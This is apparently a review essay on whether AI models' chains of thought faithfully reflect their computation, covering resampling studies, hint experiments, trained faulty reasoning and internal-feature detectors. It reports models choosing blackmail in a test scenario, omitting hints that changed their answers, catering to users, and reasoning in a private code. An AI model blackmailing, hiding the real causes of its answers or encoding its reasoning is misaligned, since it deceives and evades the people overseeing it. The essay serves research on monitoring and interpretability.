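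The last three types mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, and the direction of the effect was inconsistent. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. One likely reason is that models can easily ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its context. After the hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model kept discussing Kyle's keycard. When it generated "However, that's speculative" itself, in response to a specific plan, it moved on to another plan.

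| Immediate effect of the inserted sentence | Hand-written | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: change of plan | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Maths: no effect | 9.2% | 32.3% |
| Maths: change of plan | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, hand-written and resampled edits changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the large difference in final outcomes must have come from what happened later. On maths problems, the model ignored its own sentences more often than hand-written ones, so resampling is not always better. But an unchanged answer after a hand-written edit is poor evidence that the text did not matter, since the model may have corrected or ignored a sentence it would never have written.

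### Tracing an edit through the reasons it changes

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues edited the prompt. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decide whether to interview an applicant for an IT job, and changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name, and continued each chain once from every sentence. For each résumé, they sorted the sentences from these chains into 32 groups by meaning.

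This gives two numbers for each group: how much the name changed how often it appeared, and how much writing it changed the chance of an interview. In the comparison of Black women with white men, the correlation between the two numbers was 0.25. The name therefore tended to shift the model towards reasons that affected the decision, in the direction of the known bias, but the correlation is weak. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. That regression did not use resampling and was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, so the percentage is uncertain.

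The experiment also shows why frequency alone is misleading. Texts containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but writing the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Writing "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points. If an edit changed how often both sentences appeared, the change in the second sentence's frequency would matter more to the decision.

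### How much of the text carries the computation

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses resampling on maths problems to estimate how much each step changes the chance that the model will reach its final answer. With 50 runs per step, the difference between the estimates for two neighbouring steps can have a standard error of 10 percentage points, as large as the smallest effect the study is designed to detect. Testing 300 steps separately at the 5% level would produce about 15 false positives. The study therefore tests for jumps that persist across many neighbouring steps.

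For Qwen3-1.7B without its extended reasoning mode, only 1.8% of steps were consequential by this standard, and the share was even lower with the mode on. In one text, two self-checks looked equally important, but one had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps did poorly, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A reader comparing two chains of thought is therefore unlikely to see which differences mattered.

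A step with no measured effect can still be necessary. If a model always works out a certain intermediate result, writing it down does not change the chance of the final answer, because the model would have written it anyway. Removing the step and keeping everything else fixed asks a different question. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with AttriCoT, a leave-one-out method for sentences or other units of text. It measures how much less probable each later unit becomes:

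$$\beta_{\tau,t}\approx\frac{1}{|y_t|}\Big[\log P(y_t\mid\text{all earlier units})-\log P(y_t\mid\text{all except }y_\tau)\Big]$$

Here y_τ is the removed unit, y_t is a later unit, and |y_t| is the length of y_t in tokens. The later text is already written, so the model only has to score it. The method needs about one pass through the model for each unit in the prompt and the output.

Wei and colleagues tested four models on five sets of maths, science, knowledge and logic questions. They compared AttriCoT with other methods in a deletion test, which measured how much the probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of its closest competitor, depending on the model. It also beat language models prompted to rank the units. But a deletion test favours leave-one-out methods, as Ju and colleagues warned.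 AttriCoT can also miss a step whose content appears twice.

AttriCoT found that influence stayed fairly constant through the middle of most texts and changed mainly near the beginning and end. This is consistent with the 1.8% figure, because removing a sentence can make the exact words that follow less probable even if the model would have reached the same answer by another path. The prompt's influence was strongest at the start, declined, and usually rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through, perhaps because the models were checking their answers against the question.

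*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) examines how the role of the reasoning text depends on the difficulty of the problem. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer became wrong on GSM8K, a broad knowledge test (MMLU), and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BBH).

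| Tasks | Gemma's normal accuracy | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on tasks that were harder for them. DeepSeek, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed it much less often, and its rate did not rise as steadily with difficulty. The type of error also varied by task, with wrong numbers in GSM8K and wrong statements in the others. When Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into BBH's multistep arithmetic problems, Gemma's answer became wrong in 64.5% of cases.

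In their regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8%. This probably overstates the contrast. The regression ranks multistep arithmetic as the hardest category, but wrong statements spoiled only 18.6% of the answers in that category, fewer than on MMLU. The scoring of BBH was also too harsh. When people checked a random sample, the rate on BBH was 24% instead of 44%, compared with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but the differences between them shrank.

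These errors are also the kind of artificial edit that had little effect in the blackmail scenario. On GSM8K, Gemma may have used most of the other text but ignored a wrong number because the correct one was still in the question. The low rate shows that a single inserted error rarely determined the answer, but it doesn't show that the chain of thought had no effect on it.

### When the answer stays the same

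Most of these measures are based on whether the answer changes when a step does. This is a problem for unstable explanations, where the edit typically doesn't change the answer. If a model recommends the loan in every run, whatever reasons it writes, each reason has a measured effect of zero, even though the model might rely on steady income in some runs and on low debt in others. Macar and colleagues chose résumés for which the model's answer varied because their method depends on that variation.

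One solution is to measure effects on later steps, as AttriCoT does. An experimenter could apply the same approach to the prompt by sampling texts from the original prompt and calculating how probable each text is under the original and edited prompts. If the edit has no effect, the two probabilities are equal for every text, apart from rounding, so random sampling cannot cause a false alarm. The average difference in log probability estimates how far apart the two distributions are. This method does not require grouping texts by meaning, but it counts harmless changes in phrasing as well as changes in reasons.

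AttriCoT would also take far less computation than resampling. With 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of thought of 200 sentences requires 20,000 new texts, while AttriCoT needs little more than 200 passes. Even experiments that vary only a few conditions require many texts. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserts hints into the reasoning, used 45,000 texts for 50 questions and three models. Scoring existing texts avoids most of this computation, but only resampling shows what the model would have written instead.

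A reliable shift between the two sets of texts proves that the edit changed what the model wrote. In the loan example, the model may have relied less on steady income after the edit. It may instead have relied on income just as much but mentioned it less often, which would make its report less complete. Or it may never have used income, and under both prompts gave a plausible reason for a decision it had already reached another way. More samples would make the estimates of 62% and 48% more precise, but they would not distinguish between these possibilities, because all three would produce the same two numbers.

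## Checking chains of thought against known or measured computation

To find out why the loan model cited steady income less often after the edit, researchers need information about its computation from a source other than the text. They have obtained such information by adding hints that visibly change a model's answer, by training models to reason in a known way, and by measuring a network's internal values.

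### Hints that the text leaves out

Hint experiments can detect misses, which are cases where the computation changes but the explanation doesn't show it. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably changed the computation. The chain of thought usually changes too, because it now has to support a different answer, but if it doesn't mention the hint, it omits the cause of the switch.

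Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a pattern in the position of the answers, or an expert's supposed opinion, could sway language models whose chains of thought never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

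Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each text by whether it relied on the hint. The share that did averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, with little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's share was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A rate from one hint experiment therefore may not hold in another, even for the same model.

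The rate also depends on the hint and on which judge evaluates the text. Young's second judge searched for keywords, then passed the remaining texts to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen answer key | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
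| Answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The largest disagreement is over the professor's opinion. A keyword search counts any mention of it, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the text depended on it. The keyword search would count a text that mentions the professor, promises to check independently and then argues for the professor's option, but Sonnet might not.

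Some of the apparent misses may be correct reports, because an answer can change by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and a model can give different answers on two runs even without random sampling. The sixth hint, which is not in the table, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only reordered the options so that the wrong one came first, and the answer moved to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If as many answers moved by chance after the "earlier answer" hint, they would make up 186 of its 650 cases, and a text that left out the hint would be right in those cases. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%, assuming that none of the 186 texts mentioned the hint. The correction would be small for the hints that moved half of the answers.

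### The same cue by another route

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a different kind of cue, a sign of the user's preferences. In one scenario, the model advises on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in data that a software tool returns. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer them.

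Among answers that matched the preference, the text of all 15 models was less likely to record a decision to follow it when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded the decision less often for raw material than for a summary. The tool and the user's message delivered exactly the same words, so moving a cue from one to the other is an input edit that changes the explanation.

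It is harder to tell whether the chains of thought became less faithful. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half of the time even if the cue had no influence. The measured match rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. This makes it more likely that the cue influenced the answers, but they cannot tell which of the matching answers it caused. If models use tool returns less, more of the matches are coincidences, and in those cases a chain of thought that records no decision to follow the cue is accurate.

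Instructing models to attribute all information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unrecorded matches between the two routes for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because more matches with cues from the user's message went unrecorded.

Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning text helps someone who already has the answer. They gave GPT-5.6-Luna, a language model, the conversation and had it score how far the answer catered to the user. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tailored answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untailored one; guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning text. Removing the text lowered it by only 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

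### When leaving out a hint is not misreporting

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that omitting a hint does not by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful. Suppose a hint points to option C, and the model looks for arguments for C, finds a persuasive one and relies on it. If the chain of thought reports that argument but not why the model looked for it, it is accurate about the argument but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava recommend adding tests that corrupt the reasoning or trace its effect on the answer. In this example, corrupting the argument for C should change the answer if the model relied on it, but not if the hint was enough.

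Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A helpful hint may point to an answer the model would have reached anyway, and its written reasoning could then be a fair account of how it got there.

The objection weakens the hint experiments as a measure of how often chains of thought are false, but it does less to defend chains of thought as a way of detecting changes in the model's reasoning. Someone who compares the chains of thought before and after the hint wants to know why the answer changed, and in many cases the text does not contain the reason.

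### Models trained to have a known fault

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model to show specific faults. They used three puzzle tasks, including counting business days between dates, that a comparable model solved with written reasoning but mostly failed without it. They also trained a version on ordinary correct reasoning to serve as the normal model.

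Their three tests measure how the probability of the model's answer changes when they remove the text, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning about another task. The first, called necessity, is

$$\text{Nec}=\frac{\log p_{\text{with}}-\log p_{\text{without}}}{-\big(\log p_{\text{with}}+\log p_{\text{without}}\big)}$$

where the two probabilities are those of the same answer with and without the text. A score near 0 means that the model does not need the text, and a score near 1 means that it does.

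| Trained fault | How the researchers produced it | Test that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written for a fixed answer | The prompt contains the answer | Removing the text |
| Reasoning in a private code | A codebook replaces numbers and key words | Paraphrasing the text |
| Reasoning unrelated to the task | The text discusses another puzzle | Replacing the text |

Each test distinguished models with its target fault from the normal model on all three tasks, although the signal from paraphrasing faded later in training. Liu and colleagues compare average scores over many questions, so their results show that the groups differ but not how often a test would be wrong about a single text.

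The faults were also easy for the tests to detect. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the model with a fixed answer could still copy that answer from its prompt. A model that settles on an answer internally before writing would be a harder case. The replacement test used the same kind of irrelevant text that the third model had learned to write. The necessity formula can also exaggerate small effects. It gives 0.84 when the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and 0.83 when it falls only from 0.99 to 0.90.

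### Arithmetic with a written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong made the reasoning simple enough to specify completely. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sums with one written step, such as

$$2\times 9-19\;\rightarrow\;18-19\;\rightarrow\;96$$

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. A model can calculate the final number from the written step, 18 − 19, or directly from the original expression. Both methods give the same correct chain, so the researchers tell them apart by replacing the 18 with a random number. If the answer changes to match, the model uses the written step, and if it stays at 96, the model doesn't.

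Researchers trained many models on data in which some of the written numbers were wrong. When few of the intermediate steps were wrong, the models learned to use them. Above a certain error rate, which depended on how often the original expression was wrong, the models increasingly ignored the steps. This happened because the final answers in the training data always came from the uncorrupted expression. If 30% of the steps are wrong and only 1% of the original expressions are, the step leads to the right answer about 70% of the time and the original expression about 99%.

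Even so, the switch did not happen as soon as skipping the step became slightly more accurate. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute the delay to a preference for simpler rules in training, since using the step takes one operation and evaluating the full expression takes two. When the original expression was made longer, the models stayed faithful at higher error rates. With moderate noise, a single model could also use the step at first and later skip it. In between, it used a mixture of the two, and its predictions temporarily became less certain.

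The same pair of explanations can therefore mean different things in different models. Suppose an edit changes the written step from 18 − 19 to 17 − 19 and the answer stays at 96. If the model ignores the step, this is a false alarm. If the model normally uses it, the answer should have become 95, so something else in the computation must have changed too. Nobody could tell these cases apart from the text alone. The experiment covers one short task and very small models, so the error rates at which faithfulness broke down can't be applied to language models trained on ordinary text.

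### Models that report known preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose according to numerical preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one type. Macbeth, for instance, always chooses between two condos. Each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and picks the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

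The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model used. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people want from a condo does not explain the result.

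Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. GPT-4o's reports accounted for 29% of the variance in the weights before this training and 55% after it. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models had before the experiment.

These short reports describe a habit, whereas a chain of thought accompanies a single decision. The estimated weights also summarise the pattern in the model's choices without showing the mechanism that produces them. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models inspect their own processes or learned to describe them in some other way.

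A small addition to the design could directly test how explanations respond to input edits. Suppose two characters each choose between condos, one caring mainly about ceiling height and the other about quiet. If one condo is better on both counts, replacing one name with the other leaves the choice the same but changes the weights that produced it. A faithful report of those weights should change when the name does, but not after an edit that leaves the name alone. Planted models with a switch could provide a similar test for attributions.

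### Comparing the text with a traced circuit

Ordinary language models come without a known answer, so researchers have tried to measure one. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look for a mismatch between a chain of thought and the circuits active while the model writes it. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

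1. In each sentence, select a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence and what follows.
2. Trace how the network produced the last of these tokens, using a simplified copy of the network made of features, units meant to stand for single concepts.
3. Compress each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers, and link the sentences by order and similarity to form an internal graph.
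4. Build a second graph in the same way from the network's average internal state, in one middle layer, while it processed each sentence.
5. Calculate how far apart the two graphs are, and call the text unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A large distance may come from a flaw in the method rather than a real mismatch. The simplified copy may not compute what the real network does, and the selected tokens may omit important ones. The circuits describe how the model wrote each sentence, not whether the sentence affected the final answer. The second graph also comes from internal values, so the method compares two measurements of the network and does not directly use what a reader would understand from the text.

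The distance also has no fixed meaning. The researchers trained the method to give small distances to texts that people had labelled faithful and large ones to texts labelled unfaithful, so it learned to predict those labels using internal values. The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also tested language models as judges. The table shows F1 scores for chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were labelled unfaithful with the share of texts labelled unfaithful that the method flagged.

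| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model judging the whole text | Language model judging each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60.8 | 77.7 | 59.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 71.5 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Mathematics | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Biology | 79.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 |

Shen, Tan and colleagues report that CIE-Scorer gets the best results on all four sets, but their comparison leaves out the judge that reads the whole text, which averages 73.6 to CIE-Scorer's 71.2. The two may not have been tested on identical questions, because CIE-Scorer needs some of the data for training, but the internal measurements bring no clear advantage in predicting the labels. Detectors also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects, mostly keeping less than half of their F1 score.

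### Removing shared features

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on the network and need no human labels. They ask whether an answer after written reasoning depends on the same internal features as a direct answer:

1. Ask the model for a direct answer and record its internal state at the answer.
2. Ask it to reason first and record the state at the same point.
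3. Convert both states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a state with a small number of active units.
4. Find the features that are active in both, subtract them from the state for the direct answer, and measure how much less probable that answer becomes.

In symbols, the result is

$$\Delta p=P(\hat y\mid r)-P(\hat y\mid r')$$

where ŷ is the answer, r is the original state and r′ is the state without the shared features. The researchers use only questions where both ways of answering lead to the same answer.

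Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing an equal number of the most active ones. Removing other features at random had almost no effect, so the shared features matter to the answer. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Overlap between circuits was similarly poor at predicting whether they transferred.

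The result also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so two researchers who each measured only one layer might reach different conclusions. The autoencoder can omit or merge features, and subtracting many features at once may put the network in a state it would never normally reach. For one model, two other autoencoder settings gave similar falls in probability, with correlations above 0.8, but the overlap varied more.

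The test does not check the claims in the text. According to automatic descriptions of the features, some features with a large effect never appeared in the written reasoning, and some of the reasoning matched none of the most active features. A text could give an irrelevant argument for the right answer and still lead to much the same internal state at the end. A high score shows that the two ways of answering share a basis, but not that the text describes it.

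### Human labels

A benchmark for these methods needs chains of thought already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For FaithCoT-Bench, two specialists labelled nearly 1,200 from four models and marked about a third as unfaithful. They looked for eight warning signs, of which skipped steps and one-sided explanations were the most common. They discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

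This agreement shows that both people applied the criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria track the computation, which neither of them could see. Shen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the internal reasoning is unobservable and call the warning signs practical substitutes for it. These substitutes can fail with the arithmetic transformers, where a model that ignores its written step still produces a complete and correct chain, which a reader would probably call faithful. Conversely, a text that skips a step might accurately describe a network that also skipped it.

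Labels based on reading also favour methods based on reading. Language models that judged the whole text did best overall, and they look for much the same signs as the annotators. But on texts from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, their F1 scores were only 42 to 55, while calling every text in the benchmark unfaithful would give an F1 of about 50. Most methods that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes scored below that, but this may be partly because they measure whether the text affects the answer, which is not what the annotators judged.

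Labels written by a language model have the same limitation. This matters less in the hint experiments, because the judge decides only whether the text acknowledges the hint, and the evidence that the computation changed comes from the answer.

### Labels from the answer itself

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks where the answer shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. For example, if two methods of solving a problem lead to different final numbers, the number shows which method the model used, and a chain of thought that describes the other method is unfaithful. An automatic procedure labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks of this kind.

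Most existing measures of faithfulness did little better than guessing. They tended to give the same result regardless of the text, and did worse on longer texts. The best measure for whole texts had an AUROC of 0.70. A different measure was best for single steps, with an AUROC of only 0.59. Both required a lot of computation, and neither did well outside the setting where it was best.

These labels are better evidence than a reader's impression because they depend on what the model must have computed. But they cover only tasks where that computation can be inferred from the answer. Sun (2026) argues more generally in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure of explanations is enough for every task. Each label also applies to only one text, so a measure could be good at detecting unfaithful texts and still fail to detect that an edit had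 changed the computation.

The measures also often disagree with each other. On the same mathematics texts from Llama, the test that inserts mistakes predicted the human labels with an F1 of 66.7, while the test that shuffles the answer options had an F1 of 16.7. Young reports that automatic judges can disagree even on whether a text acknowledges a hint, with a kappa as low as 0.06 for the professor's opinion. Some disagreement is legitimate. Liu and colleagues' model with a private code needs its text but fails when that text is paraphrased, so two of their tests should give it opposite verdicts. Taking a vote among the measures would therefore combine answers to different questions.

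Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoid labels by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They found that models' explanations of their own answers consistently improved these predictions, though imperfectly. An experimenter could run the same test before and after editing an input. If the loan model stops citing steady income after the edit, an observer should expect income to affect its decision less than before, and the experimenter can check this by varying the income. A correct prediction would be evidence that the model's behaviour on similar inputs had changed, even if the explanation misdescribed the mechanism.
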